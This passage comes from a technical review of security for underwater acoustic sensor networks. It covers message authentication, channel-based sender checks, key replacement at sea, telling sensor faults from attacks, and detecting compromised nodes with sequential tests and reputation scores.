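Any defence fitted before deployment may also become less effective over time. Omeke and colleagues cite a fall in an underwater model's accuracy from 95 per cent at deployment to 78 per cent after six months and 61 per cent after a year, as sensors drift, marine growth covers them and the seasons change. Those figures may not apply to ship classifiers, but a defence that passed its tests in the first week would need testing again.

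A recent benchmark for underwater communication signals offers a model for such tests. In *Heterogeneous 2D/1D Signal Representation Fusion for Underwater Acoustic Modulation Recognition*, Qian, An and colleagues (2026) test classifiers separately on familiar conditions, weak signals, unseen environments and unseen signal settings, then on two sets of recordings from shallow seas without further training. The benchmark contains no attacks. If researchers built the same series of tests for ship noise and repeated each one with an interferer playing, they could tell how much of a classifier's failure came from the attacker and how much from sea conditions.

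## Authenticating messages between underwater nodes

A classifier that resists false sound is of little use if an attacker can change its report on the way to the fusion centre. Diamant, Casari and Tomasin (2018), in *Cooperative Authentication in Underwater Acoustic Sensor Networks*, observe that underwater acoustic messages are rarely encrypted because of physical and performance limits. They expect published standards for these messages to make attacks more likely.

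### Forgery, alteration, replay and suppression

Suppose node 4 detects a submarine and reports "target" at 02:14. An attacker on the link could change the report to "no target" or jam it. The attacker could also replay a genuine "no target" report recorded earlier, or forge a new one in node 4's name.

The usual defence against invented and altered reports is a message authentication code. The node and the fusion centre share a secret key k, and the node sends a short tag with each report:

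tag = first n bits of HMAC(k, report, counter, time).

HMAC is a standard function that scrambles a secret key and the message into a fixed number of bits, called a tag. The fusion centre repeats the calculation and rejects the report if its result differs from the tag it received. Someone without the key can only guess the tag.

Encryption alone does not prevent tampering. *Secure Cooperation of Autonomous Mobile Sensors Using an Underwater Acoustic Network* points out that an adversary can flip bits in an encrypted message and cause predictable changes in the decrypted text. An attacker could change a one-bit report from "target" to "no target" without being able to read it. The paper's network therefore authenticates every message and encrypts only those that need to stay secret.

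A replayed report has a valid tag, so the node also numbers and timestamps each report. The tag must cover both the number and the timestamp, or an attacker could rewrite them.

| What the attacker does | Authentication code | Counter | Timestamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invents a report | Prevents it | No effect | No effect |
| Alters a report | Prevents it | No effect | No effect |
| Replays a report that has already arrived | No effect | Prevents it | Prevents it once the report is too old |
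| Blocks a report and delivers it later | No effect | Prevents it only if a newer report has arrived | Prevents it once the report is too old |
| Blocks a report for good | No effect | Reveals a gap when the next report arrives | No effect |

The timestamp cannot replace the counter. Sound takes 6.7 seconds to cross 10 kilometres and the nodes' clocks drift, so the fusion centre has to accept reports that are several seconds old, and an attacker could replay one within that time. None of the three measures stops an attacker from suppressing reports, but if nodes report on a fixed schedule, even when they have detected nothing, the fusion centre can detect that reports are missing.

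### The cost of a tag on a slow link

The overhead of authentication depends on the length of the tag. The table assumes a link of 150 bits a second, a 64-bit JANUS header and the 8-byte report from Altaf and colleagues' ship identifier. The report already includes the time, and each protected message also carries a two-byte counter. The last column gives the average time an attacker would need to find a valid tag by sending repeated guesses over the same link.

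| Message | Size | Time to send | Average time to guess the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 128 bits | 0.85 seconds | No tag to guess |
| Two-byte tag | 160 bits | 1.07 seconds | 9.7 hours |
| Four-byte tag | 176 bits | 1.17 seconds | 80 years |
| Full 32-byte tag | 400 bits | 2.67 seconds | Beyond any practical limit |

*Secure Cooperation of Autonomous Mobile Sensors Using an Underwater Acoustic Network* uses a four-byte authentication tag because a full tag would be about two and a half times as long as the messages it protects. A blind guess has a 1 in 2³² chance of succeeding, or about 1 in 4.3 billion. The slow underwater link limits how fast an attacker can guess, whereas an attacker on the internet might make billions of attempts quickly. Thousands of bad tags arriving at a fusion centre would also be a sign that something was wrong.

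*Cumulative Message Authentication Codes for Resource-Constrained IoT Networks* (2020) describes a way to get the strength of a full tag while adding only as many bytes to each message as a short one. The method spreads each full tag over several messages, so the receiver has weak assurance at once and full assurance after the last piece arrives. If a node reported once an hour and sent four bytes of the tag each time, a 32-byte tag would take about eight hours to arrive, which is too late for an alarm but useful for checking a log.

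Tests at sea suggest that the overhead is tolerable. *A Secure Communication Suite for Underwater Acoustic Sensor Networks* reports that the overhead of its cryptography was indistinguishable from the ordinary effect of changing sea conditions. Setting up secure routes between nodes added less than 6 per cent to the traffic.

### Recognising a sender by its echoes

Trusted nodes can also check a sender by how its message travels through the water. The direct sound and its echoes arrive in a pattern that depends on the transmitter's location, so the nodes can compare this pattern with the one they expect from the claimed sender.

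One feature is the number of arrivals strong enough to count. Another is the delay spread,

√[Σ(τᵢ − τ₀)² / (m − 1)],

where τ₀ is the time of the first arrival, τᵢ the times of the later ones and m the number of arrivals. If three echoes follow the direct sound by 10, 20 and 40 milliseconds, the delay spread is 26.5 milliseconds. An impostor elsewhere might produce only two echoes, at 5 and 8 milliseconds, for a delay spread of 6.7.

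Diamant and colleagues chose their features based on more than 100 experiments off the Israeli coast. The number of arrivals and the delay spread differed most between locations while staying fairly steady over time. Each recording lasted at least 10 seconds, which is weak evidence that the features stay steady for months. The researchers rejected the Doppler shift, a change in pitch caused by motion, because an attacker can easily imitate it.

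In *Authentication of Underwater Acoustic Transmissions via Machine Learning Techniques*, Bragagnolo, Ardizzon and colleagues gave each trusted node a small neural network. Its four inputs are the number of arrivals, their average power, the delay spread and a running average of the received power. It outputs a score for how genuine the message seems. The nodes send their scores to the fusion centre, which either averages them or passes them to a second neural network.

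This design must be trained on examples of the attacker's transmissions. When there are none, each node can use an autoencoder, a network that compresses the four features and then reconstructs them. The autoencoder is trained only on genuine messages, so it should reconstruct an impostor's features poorly, and the node treats a large error as a warning.

In a simulation with three trusted nodes, the combined neural networks separated genuine from false messages perfectly. When a simpler classifier replaced the second network, it accepted a false message about once in 10,000 messages and rejected a genuine one about as often. With autoencoders, averaging the nodes' results worked better than using the best single node, but adding a second autoencoder did not help. The simulated impostor was horizontally close to the genuine sender but 460 metres deeper, which probably made it easier to recognise.

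The group also used data from a sea trial near Hadera, Israel, in May 2017. A transmitter hung from a pier served as the genuine sender, and another hung from a boat about a kilometre away served as the impostor. Both kinds of network separated the two without error, but the trial used only one receiver, so it did not test combining scores from several nodes. The networks also trained on data from the same trial, and the researchers could choose the dividing threshold after seeing the scores. The paper concludes that a few hundred metres between the transmitters would be enough, but the trial did not test a distance that short.

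In *Machine Learning-Based Distributed Authentication of UWAN Nodes with Limited Shared Information*, Ardizzon, Diamant and colleagues (2022) let each trusted node send up to three numbers instead of one score. The extra numbers let the fusion centre detect relationships between the features that different nodes measure. They collected data off Eilat, Israel, in January 2022, with three anchored floats as trusted nodes and four drifting transmitters.

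The trial produced only 30 minutes of measurements, too few to train the networks. The researchers therefore fitted a distribution to each feature and generated 100,000 artificial values from it. They also added a correlation between the trusted nodes, ranging from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The table gives the error rates, each the average of the false alarm and missed detection probabilities, for a correlation of 0.7 with two numbers from each node.

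| How the nodes' networks learned | Error rate |
|---|---|
| To compress and restore the features | Above 10% |
| To restore the features and also judge the message | 1.52% |
| Jointly with the fusion centre's network | 1.16% |

With complete correlation, the error rate fell below 0.01 per cent. These figures depend heavily on the correlation, which the researchers set rather than measured, so they are not error rates for the sea off Eilat. They do support the narrower conclusion that a few numbers from each node can be more useful than a single verdict.

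Checking the channel can take more transmission time than cryptography, although it is often described as the less demanding option, because the trusted nodes have to report what they heard. If each sends two four-byte numbers with a JANUS header over a 150-bit-a-second link, three nodes need 2.6 seconds in total to check one message. A four-byte cryptographic tag takes 0.2 seconds. Both studies also assume that the attacker cannot interfere with the trusted nodes' reports, but protecting those reports in practice would probably require cryptography or cables. The method makes more sense where the trusted nodes are buoys with radio links.

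### Drifting nodes and nearby attackers

If a node moves, its echoes change, so the fusion centre may reject its genuine messages. Omeke and colleagues give drift speeds from centimetres a second in deep water to metres a second in tidal zones. At 5 centimetres a second, a free-floating node moves 180 metres in an hour.

The Eilat transmitters drifted at about a quarter of a knot, so each moved some 230 metres during the half-hour of measurements. The two used as the genuine sender and the impostor started roughly 100 metres apart, if the transmitters were numbered in order along the line. But the study generated its artificial data as if each transmitter's features had one fixed distribution, which discarded the order in which they changed. It therefore does not show how well the trained networks would work an hour later.

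*Authentication by Location Tracking in Underwater Acoustic Networks* describes a way to authenticate moving nodes by predicting their positions. A neural network estimates the sender's position from the sound at several hydrophones, and a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects, predicts the next position from earlier ones. The receiver rejects the message if the estimate is too far from the prediction. The first ten messages need cryptographic authentication so that the track starts from the right node.

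In a simulation of San Diego Bay, the impostor started 500 metres from the genuine sender and copied its motion. The false alarm and missed detection probabilities were both 2.4 per cent. The simulated node sent a message every 10 seconds, so with that false alarm probability the receiver would reject about 200 genuine messages a day. Reducing the number of hydrophones from 50 to ten raised the average position error from 74 to 117 metres.

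This method works only if messages are frequent. A vehicle that moves at two metres a second and reports once an hour could be seven kilometres away by its next message, so the filter can predict little about its position.

None of these tests placed the impostor within a few tens of metres of the genuine sender. In Bragagnolo and colleagues' simulation, the transmitter's position varied by up to 10 metres, and the network learned to treat signals from all those positions as coming from the same sender. It would therefore probably accept an impostor that close at the same depth.

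A more skilled attacker could filter the signal so that it arrives with the expected echoes. Diamant and colleagues argue that this typically works for only one receiver at a time, since the signal takes a different path to each. This is the strongest argument for using several trusted nodes. Ardizzon and colleagues left testing such an attack for future work.

Different test sites also make results hard to compare. Li and Chitre (2026), in *Underwater Acoustic Channel Library*, note that underwater communication has no widely accepted standard channel models. Their free library contains channels measured at sea in shallow and deep water, with fixed and moving platforms. Researchers could use it to test one authentication method under many conditions. To test the method against a nearby impostor, they would still need recordings of two transmitters close together.

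### A genuine sender can send a false report

Authentication can confirm who sent a report but not whether the report is true. A captured node with valid keys passes authentication, and if it is still at its mooring, its echoes also match those expected from that position. An uncompromised node that picks up false sounds from a loudspeaker passes too, so the fusion centre also has to monitor the nodes' behaviour.

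Channel checks help if an attacker copies a node's key and transmits from somewhere else, because the tag is valid but the echoes don't match those expected from the real node's position. Giving every node its own key also limits the damage. If all nodes share one key, an attacker who opens one node and extracts the key can impersonate any of them.

### Replacing keys and algorithms at sea

The algorithms used to create authentication tags can also become unsafe while a node is in the water. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, 2026). They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said that the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which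 are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027.

A node on the seabed may have to work for years with whatever its designers installed, because collecting nodes to replace their software is expensive. Omeke and colleagues put the cost of a research vessel at $20,000 to $50,000 a day. Three days before the joint statement, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had advised operators of national security systems to list the public-key algorithms they use and to prioritise equipment that they cannot patch. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the advice gives the ability to replace an algorithm as much importance as the algorithm's strength.

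Keys need replacing even if the algorithm is sound. A two-byte counter has 65,536 values, so a node that reports once a minute runs out after 45 days. If the counter then restarts under the same key, old tags become valid again, and only the timestamp prevents a replay. Sending a new 32-byte key takes only 1.7 seconds at 150 bits a second, but the message must be encrypted, and an attacker may record it. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports an NSA warning that adversaries already collect encrypted data to decrypt later. Someone who recorded a key change today and broke the encryption in two years could forge reports from any node still using that key. Loading a supply of keys before deployment avoids this risk, though an attacker who captures the node gets all its remaining keys.

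Replacing an algorithm over an acoustic link is much slower. A 100-kilobyte software update would take about an hour and a half at 150 bits a second. If the node's receiver drew three watts, the update would use 4.4 watt-hours, nearly half the energy stored in the smallest batteries that Omeke and colleagues describe. The node also has to verify that the update is genuine. ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum standards, produces digital signatures of at least 2,420 bytes. Sending one would take more than two minutes, which is acceptable for a rare update but too long for every report.

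Designers can avoid most of this traffic by installing, before deployment, two algorithms that rely on different mathematics, so that a short command can switch between them. The second algorithm should authenticate that command, because an attacker who had broken the first could otherwise forge the command or block the switch by sending false commands.

Switching once to a post-quantum algorithm may not be enough either. In research separate from the joint statement, Anthropic found a method that weakens the mathematical basis of ML-DSA and a related encryption standard, ML-KEM. Otto reports that the method poses no practical threat, but that the company is now somewhat less confident in both standards over the long run. A node deployed with ML-DSA in 2027 may therefore need a different algorithm before anyone recovers it.

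## Recognising a compromised sensor

A valid authentication tag proves which node sent a report, but not that the report is accurate. If node 4 sends a validly tagged report of a tanker that no neighbouring node hears, ocean conditions may have changed, the sensor may be faulty, someone may be playing false sound into the water, or an attacker may control the node.

Many strange sensor reports have innocent causes. Omeke and colleagues say that marine growth builds up on exposed surfaces within days and can disable a sensor within months. Stork and colleagues' reservoir hydrophones picked up every vehicle on the road along the dam. Rubber dampers did not help because the vibrating wall also shook the water in front of it. The team had to move the hydrophones at least 10 metres from the wall.

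| Sign | Changing ocean | Faulty sensor | False sound in the water | Byzantine node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes affected | Most, often gradually | Usually one | Those within range of the loudspeaker | Those the attacker controls |
| Arrival times and levels | Slightly wrong for many nodes | Wrong in the same way for every sound | Fit the loudspeaker's position | Anything the attacker chooses to send |
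| Response to a known sound | Changes at many nodes | Wrong | Correct | Correct if the attacker recognises the test |
| Stored sound, run through a trusted classifier | Matches the report | Matches, if the fault is in the hydrophone | Matches the report | Differs, unless the attacker also rewrote the recording |
| Software check | Passes | Usually passes | Passes | Fails, unless the attacker can fake the answer |

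### Arrival times and loudness

Suppose nodes A and B are 6 kilometres apart, and a cargo ship is 10 kilometres from A on the side away from B. Its sound reaches B four seconds after A and about 4 decibels quieter, assuming open water. An attacker imitates the ship with a loudspeaker 100 metres from A in the same direction. The delay is still four seconds, but the sound is now 36 decibels quieter at B than at A, which exposes the imitation.

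More nodes make timing more useful. On a flat map, three nodes give two time differences, which are just enough to fix a position, so a false time usually leads to a wrong position without any contradiction. A fourth node can reveal that the times are inconsistent. Identifying the node with the false time requires a fifth, so that investigators can leave out each node in turn and still have four to compare.

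Spiesberger and Bonnel (2026), in *Blinded Evaluation of Oceanic Sound Source Locations via Sequential Bound Estimation*, tested such calculations at sea. A ship had set off 219 explosive charges south of Martha's Vineyard, Massachusetts, in May 2022, and five receivers about 6 kilometres apart recorded them. Spiesberger calculated a region for each explosion without knowing its true position. Bonnel then compared the regions with the true positions and found that all 219 explosions were inside their regions.

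The uncompromised receivers had large timing errors. Their time stamps jumped by several seconds between audio files, and the researchers could correct most of this only because the recorders had kept logs. Even then, the researchers allowed for an error of half a second, in which sound travels 750 metres. The speed of sound also varied by tens of metres a second over less than 10 kilometres, but a difference of 20 metres a second changes the travel time over 6 kilometres by only 0.05 seconds. A discrepancy of several seconds is therefore more likely to come from a clock fault than from variation in the speed of sound. A clock fault also shifts every sound at that node by the same amount, whereas a loudspeaker affects only the sound it plays.

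Explosions are much easier to time than ship noise. These explosions were at least 40 decibels louder than the background and started sharply, while ship noise is continuous. To time ship noise, the fusion centre has to align recordings from different nodes, and one-bit reports do not contain recordings.

Echoes can make timing useless in enclosed water. *Active Localization of Close-range Adversarial Acoustic Sources for Underwater Data Center Surveillance* (2025) found that the phase difference between two hydrophones in a test tank hardly changed with the distance between them, because of reflections from the walls, floor and surface. Reflections in a harbour or reservoir could cause similar problems.

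A missing detection can also be evidence of tampering. *Geo-spatial Location Spoofing Detection for Internet of Things* (2016) gives the example of a transmitter that delays its signals to appear on the far side of a room. The two receivers that pick up the signals register nothing wrong, but the two on the far side pick up nothing, although they should if the transmitter were really there. Similarly, if a Byzantine node reports a loud ship that does not exist, the lack of detections from neighbouring nodes is evidence against the report. This check works less well for a quiet submarine, which may really be audible to only one node.

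### Known sounds, self-tests and software checks

Playing a known sound tests the whole chain, from the water to the classifier's report. *Hydrophone characterization for the KM3NeT experiment* (2018) describes such a test for an undersea neutrino telescope. The researchers played tones at 10, 30 and 50 kilohertz at different strengths and compared the telescope's hydrophone with a reference hydrophone. A ship classifier would need the same test at much lower frequencies.

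Some networks already have reference sounds. AMADEUS, a set of hydrophones attached to the ANTARES neutrino telescope, finds the direction of a sound by comparing its arrival times with a table of expected ones. *Position reconstruction of acoustic sources with the AMADEUS Detector* (2009) includes a map of sound directions on which signals from the telescope's own positioning system appear. If those signals appeared in the wrong place, operators would know to check the hydrophones.

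Background noise can serve as a reference too. *Gain and phase calibration of sensor arrays from ambient noise* (2022) proposes a way to calibrate many sensors at once without a controlled source. The method assumes a diffuse field, in which noise arrives evenly from all directions, so a nearby shipping lane or loudspeaker could make the calibration inaccurate.

*Wave-wave interactions and deep ocean acoustics* (2013) describes a hydrophone fault found by comparing its readings with other data. Below 1 hertz, a hydrophone at the H2O seafloor observatory gave pressures far too high for the movement that seismometers beside it recorded. At 0.5 hertz, the ratio of movement to pressure was less than a hundredth of what theory predicted. Wave models agreed with the seismometers, and another observatory measured pressures about 20 decibels lower. All three comparisons pointed to a wrong value for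 the hydrophone's sensitivity. The hydrophone still worked, so a simple test of whether it was producing data would not have revealed the problem.

Built-in tests often miss partial failures. Wright explains that they check for conditions someone has defined as failure, while a degraded sensor keeps working. An electrical self-test can also pass when marine growth covers the hydrophone, because the test signal does not pass through the growth.

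A compromised node can also send false reports about its health. Wright describes Stuxnet, a computer virus that altered sensor signals so that centrifuges appeared to run normally while they were breaking apart. A software integrity check is harder to fake. The fusion centre sends the node a random number, and a protected chip combines it with a fingerprint of the software and signs the result. A 32-byte answer is short enough for a slow acoustic link. Without the protected chip, an attacker could keep a clean copy of the software and use it to calculate the right answer. Even a secure check confirms only that the node runs the approved files, so it will not detect a classifier that was poisoned before approval.

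Attackers can also pass a test by reporting accurately while it runs. If the reference signal is always a pure tone at noon, a Byzantine node can report the tone correctly and falsify everything else. A better test uses a cooperating ship that passes at irregular times and sounds like any other ship.

### Unfamiliar sounds

A classifier can also flag sounds that resemble nothing in its training data. *Multi-Spectrogram Test-Time Adaptation for Open-Set Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition* (Hu, Ding and Jiang, 2026) describes such a system for ship noise. The system converts each five-second clip into four kinds of spectrogram, summarises them with neural networks, and rejects the clip if the summary is too far from those of known ships.

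For DeepShip recordings in simulated sea conditions, the system was good at recognising background noise. It scored a noise clip as stranger than a clip of a known ship type 97.8 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For ship types missing from the training data, the figure was only 66.6 per cent. The system also rejected 32 per cent of the clips from known ship types, but it still did better overall than the other methods compared.

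In tests by Hu and colleagues, the system often rejected clips because the ship was unfamiliar, even when its type was known. It rejected 30 per cent of clips from ships in its training data, 45 per cent from new ships of a known type, and 58 per cent from unknown types. An ordinary cargo ship on its first visit can therefore trigger the warning. An attacker is more likely to use a faithful recording of a familiar cargo ship, which probably would not trigger it. The tests did not include deliberate attacks.

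Their method for noticing a change in the ocean may be more useful here. It tracks the lower quartile of the latest 600 scores, which cover 50 minutes of sound. One strange ship raises the high scores but leaves the lower quartile nearly unchanged. If the quartile rises, even familiar ships have started to sound strange, so conditions have probably changed. A loudspeaker that played for an hour could have the same effect, but only at nodes within range.

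The shape of a change in a node's average spectrum is a further clue to its cause. In simulations, a different hydrophone response changed the spectrum smoothly, and smooth functions accounted for 96 per cent of the change. An added echo produced regular ripples, and smooth functions accounted for only 8 per cent of that change. Adding ripple-shaped functions raised the figure to 89 per cent. A smooth change at one node therefore suggests that the hydrophone's response has changed, while ripples suggest a new path through the water.

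Recognising individual ships could help expose replayed recordings. If a node detects a tanker known to be in port elsewhere, someone may be playing a recording of it. *Open-Set Vessel Re-Identification from Underwater Ship-Radiated Noise* (2026) defines the task of identifying an individual ship or determining that it is new. It reports finding no earlier study on public data that tested this fully on separate passages of the same ships.

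### Telling a fault from an attack

No published experiment appears to separate all four causes in a sonar network. The closest test is in *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Abed, 2026), which simulated an oilfield with four wells and 15 instruments. The system checked the readings against physical relations, for instance that the flows from the wells must add up to the flow in the shared pipe. A classifier then chose between normal operation, a fault, weather and an attack.

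Most of the information came from the physical relations between the readings. The classifier's macro F1 was 0.82 with these relations and 0.58 without any model of how the readings should relate. Arrival times and levels could be used in the same way in a sonar network.

| Cause | Median time to alarm | Correctly identified at the alarm | Correctly identified six hours later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 7.3 hours | 74% | 79% |
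| Weather | 8.2 hours | 81% | 86% |
| Attack | 1.7 hours | 42% | 73% |

The system detected attacks sooner than other problems but misidentified them more often, because their first signs looked like those of a fault. Some faults and attacks were nearly identical by design. For example, a sensor that drifts by itself gives much the same readings as one whose output an attacker slowly shifts.

Acting immediately on the most likely cause of an alarm incurred about twice the penalty of treating every alarm as an attack, using penalties that the researchers chose themselves. Waiting six hours and sending unclear cases to an analyst incurred the lowest penalty. This result assumed that waiting carried no penalty and that the analyst recognised nearly every attack, although review still reduced the penalty when the analyst recognised only half.

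An attacker who knew the physical relations did much better. The system raised an alarm in 45 per cent of these cases but identified only 2 per cent as attacks. It also failed when the researchers moved it unchanged to a new simulated site, where it labelled every alarm an attack, but it recovered after they refitted the physical relations to normal data from that site. Drifting nodes or a new season could require similar refitting at sea, and an attacker already active could then influence what the system learned as normal.

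Other researchers look for evidence outside the measurements. *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks* (Ahsan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines computer logs with physical measurements from small power sources, and tests the method on five cases. On a sonar node, a login or software update just before the reports changed would point to an intruder. *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (Xue, Shen and colleagues, 2025) places one detector beside the equipment and another beside its controller, and proves that together they can distinguish faults from attacks on the data. In a sonar network, one check could run on the node and another ashore. If the data pass the first check but fail the second, they probably changed in transit.

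### How many reports expose a liar?

An attacker who controls a node's software can fake a single report convincingly, but a long record of disagreement with the fused decision is harder to hide. If an honest node disagrees 15 per cent of the time because of ordinary mistakes, the same node would disagree 85 per cent of the time if an attacker reversed every report.

A sequential test updates the evidence after every report. It keeps a running total,

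S = Σ ln [P(result if the node lies) / P(result if it is honest)],

where each result is an agreement or a disagreement. A disagreement adds ln(0.85/0.15), or 1.73, and an agreement subtracts the same amount. The fusion centre raises an alarm when S reaches 6.9, the point at which the results are 1,000 times as likely from a liar as from an honest node. A constant liar gains an average of (0.85 − 0.15) × 1.73, or 1.21, per report, so it takes about six reports to expose it.

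If a node reverses one report in five, it disagrees 29 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.85). In a test tuned to this reversal rate, each disagreement adds ln(0.29/0.15), or 0.66, to the score and each agreement subtracts 0.18. The average gain is only 0.063 per report, so the alarm takes about 110 reports to trigger. The table gives results for other reversal rates.

| Reports the node reverses | Disagreement with the fused decision | Reports needed to expose it | False reports sent by then |
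|---|---|---|---|
| All | 85% | 6 | 6 |
| One in two | 50% | 20 | 10 |
| One in five | 29% | 110 | 22 |
| One in ten | 22% | 400 | 40 |
| One in twenty | 18.5% | 1,500 | 75 |

An attacker who halves the rate of false reports takes roughly four times as long to expose, and so can send about twice as many in total. But those reports are spread thinly and do less harm, because a single false vote seldom changes the fused decision. In Kallas's simulations, 46 of 100 nodes were Byzantine and the fusion centre removed suspected nodes. The network was wrong 19.8 per cent of the time when the Byzantine nodes reversed every report, 2.6 per cent when they reversed 80 per cent, and 0.15 per cent when they reversed 60 per cent.

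The designer also has to choose which rate of tampering to test for. If the test is designed to catch a node that reverses every report, the score of a node that reverses one in five falls by 0.73 per report on average, and that node will probably never trigger an alarm. A test designed for the one-in-five rate detects a node that reverses every report after about 13 reports, so designing for the subtler attack adds little delay.

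An attacker can also build up a good record first. After 1,000 honest reports, the total in the test for the occasional liar would be about −54, and a node that then began to reverse one report in five could continue for nearly another 1,000 before being detected. To prevent this, the fusion centre can reset the total to zero whenever it becomes negative. But every honest node will then eventually cause a false alarm, and the theory guarantees only that these will be at least 1,000 reports apart on average, or about six weeks if nodes report hourly.

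Tests of past reports cannot catch a node that reports honestly until a submarine passes. Counting how often a node disagrees with the fused decision also fails if the node always reports no target. Suppose a target is present 1 per cent of the time, honest nodes have a detection probability of 0.8 and a false alarm probability of 0.1, and the fused decision is correct. Honest nodes then disagree with it about 10 per cent of the time, mostly because of false alarms. The compromised node disagrees only 1 per cent of the time, so it appears more reliable than the honest nodes.

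Excessive agreement can be a sign of compromise, and Kallas describes an earlier method that flags nodes whose reports are either too close to their neighbours' or too far from them. A lack of false alarms is also suspicious, because in an empty sea an honest node has less than one chance in 1,000 of sending 66 reports without one. The attacker can hide this sign by adding random false alarms. Cooperating ships provide a stronger test, because an honest node misses only one in five of them. Five misses in a row are more than 1,000 times as likely from a node that never reports a target as from an honest one.

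### Reputation scores and soft isolation

A reputation score summarises how trustworthy a node's past reports have been. In the simplest scheme Kallas tests, the fusion centre takes a majority vote on each of four successive states and counts how often each node agreed with the majority. It then removes the nodes with low counts and repeats the vote, which Kallas calls hard isolation.

His own scheme, soft isolation, replaces the count with a graded score. For each report a node sends, the fusion centre uses the reports from all the nodes to calculate how certain it can be of what that node actually decided. If the node and most of the others report a target, the node almost certainly detected one. If the node reports a target and most of the others do not, it may have made a genuine error or reversed its decision, so the certainty is lower. The fusion centre adds up each node's certainties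 over the four states and removes the nodes with the lowest totals.

Kallas compared the schemes in a network of 100 nodes, each wrong 20 per cent of the time before any tampering. With 46 Byzantine nodes that reversed every report, the network's error probability was 27.5 per cent if the fusion centre removed no nodes, 19.8 per cent with hard isolation and 13.8 per cent with soft isolation.

Despite its name, soft isolation still removes suspects. Other schemes keep them but reduce their influence. In a weighted test that Kallas reviews, the fusion centre calculates

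Λ = Π [P(uᵢ | target) / P(uᵢ | no target)]^wᵢ,

where uᵢ is the report from node i and wᵢ the weight that its reputation earns. Suppose a report of a target is eight times as likely when a target is present. With a weight of 1 it multiplies the evidence by 8, with a weight of one half by 2.8, and with a weight of 0 by 1, so it has no effect. An honest node with a temporary fault loses influence for a while and can earn it back.

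An attacker can also exploit a system that quickly restores trust in a suspicious node. Kallas describes a "hit-and-run" attack, in which a compromised node estimates how suspicious it looks, sends false reports while it seems safe, and then reports honestly until its reputation recovers. One defence gives a node a penalty point each time it looks suspicious and permanently excludes it after too many points. This stops the attacker from repeating the cycle, but it can permanently exclude honest nodes after a few temporary faults.

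The fusion centre can do better still by keeping every report and working out what each one means, as in the game described earlier. Kallas compared this with the other methods in the same 20-node network. The table shows the network's error probability when both sides choose their best strategies.

| Byzantine nodes | States observed | Majority vote | Hard isolation | Soft isolation | All reports kept |
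|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 6 | 4 | 1.7% | 0.2% | 0.06% | 0.04% |
| Exactly 8 | 4 | 12.5% | 4.4% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Exactly 9 | 4 | 27.9% | 18.6% | 12.5% | 5.5% |
| Exactly 9 | 10 | 27.9% | 7.0% | 3.7% | 0.16% |
| Each node with chance 0.3 | 4 | 7.3% | 4.8% | 4.1% | 3.5% |

Keeping all the reports helps most when the fusion centre knows how many nodes are Byzantine, which a real operator would not. In the last row, where it knows only the chance that a node is Byzantine, the advantage over soft isolation is small. All these simulations also assumed that a target is present half the time. Targets are much rarer at sea, so nodes that always report no target would be harder to detect.

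### When the majority is wrong

All these scores compare a node with a decision that the other nodes helped to make. In Kallas's network of 100 nodes, that decision was wrong more than a quarter of the time before any nodes were removed. An honest node was right 80 per cent of the time but agreed with the decision only about 64 per cent of the time. A Byzantine node agreed with it about 36 per cent of the time, instead of the 20 per cent expected if the decision were always right, so honest and Byzantine nodes became harder to tell apart.

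An attacker with a loudspeaker can make the sequential test for a constant liar flag an honest node. Suppose the loudspeaker imitates a cargo ship and eight of nine honest nodes mistake it for a real one, while the ninth is out of range. Each time the sound plays, the fused decision is "target" and the ninth node disagrees. Four disagreements in a row are enough to raise an alarm, so the attacker could play the sound four times and have the fusion centre remove the only node that was right.

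Honest nodes along a submarine's route can look compromised. If only two of nine nodes detect the submarine, the network classifies the sea as empty and counts their correct reports as disagreements. An attacker could discredit those two nodes in advance by sending quiet vehicles past them several times before the submarine's passage.

The fusion centre should base each node's reputation on outside evidence where it can, such as cooperating ships, radar contacts or recordings that an analyst has checked. It should also ignore disagreements between nodes that could not have detected the same source. Both rules leave fewer reports to score, so it takes longer to identify a compromised node.

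### Why an alarm needs a second check

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a network checks each of its fifty nodes once a day, and an uncompromised node fails 1 per cent of its checks. That gives 50 × 365 × 0.01, or about 180 false alarms a year. If an attacker compromises one node a year and the check always catches it, the network gets one true alarm in the same year.

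Sending a ship to investigate all 180 alarms would cost $3.6 million, even if each trip took only one day and the ship cost $20,000 a day, the bottom of the range that Omeke and colleagues give for a research vessel. Isolating every suspected node for two weeks would leave an average of seven of the fifty nodes out of use at any time, nearly all of them uncompromised.

A second check helps greatly if its errors are independent of the first's. If it also has a 1 per cent false alarm rate, both checks will raise the same false alarm fewer than two times a year. With the one true alarm, about one in three alarms is then real. However, if half of the first check's false alarms come from storms that also trigger the second, more than 90 a year remain and the second check helps little.

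The second check should use different evidence from the first. If disagreement with neighbours raised the alarm, comparing the node with the same neighbours adds little. A software check or a reference sound would be better, or an analyst could listen to the stored recording. No one check suits every case, because a software check will not detect a loudspeaker playing false sounds to the sensor, and a reference sound may not expose a Byzantine node.

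### Quarantine, recomputation and recovery

The response depends on what the network saved before the alarm. One channel at 16,000 samples a second and 16 bits a sample fills about 2.8 gigabytes a day, or one terabyte a year, which a node can store even if it cannot send that much. Stork and colleagues' five channels would fill 124 gigabytes a day. Their system stores all incoming data and mirrors it in case a drive fails. Mirroring does not protect against an intruder, because deleting a file can remove it from both copies. Protecting the data from an intruder requires a separate copy that nobody can alter through the network.

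When an alarm passes the second check, the fusion centre should quarantine the node. The node keeps reporting and recording, but the centre no longer counts its reports. Investigators can then collect more evidence without alerting the attacker, and the quarantine is easy to reverse if the node turns out not to be compromised. The centre can also act before they know the cause, which the oilfield simulation suggests may take hours to find.

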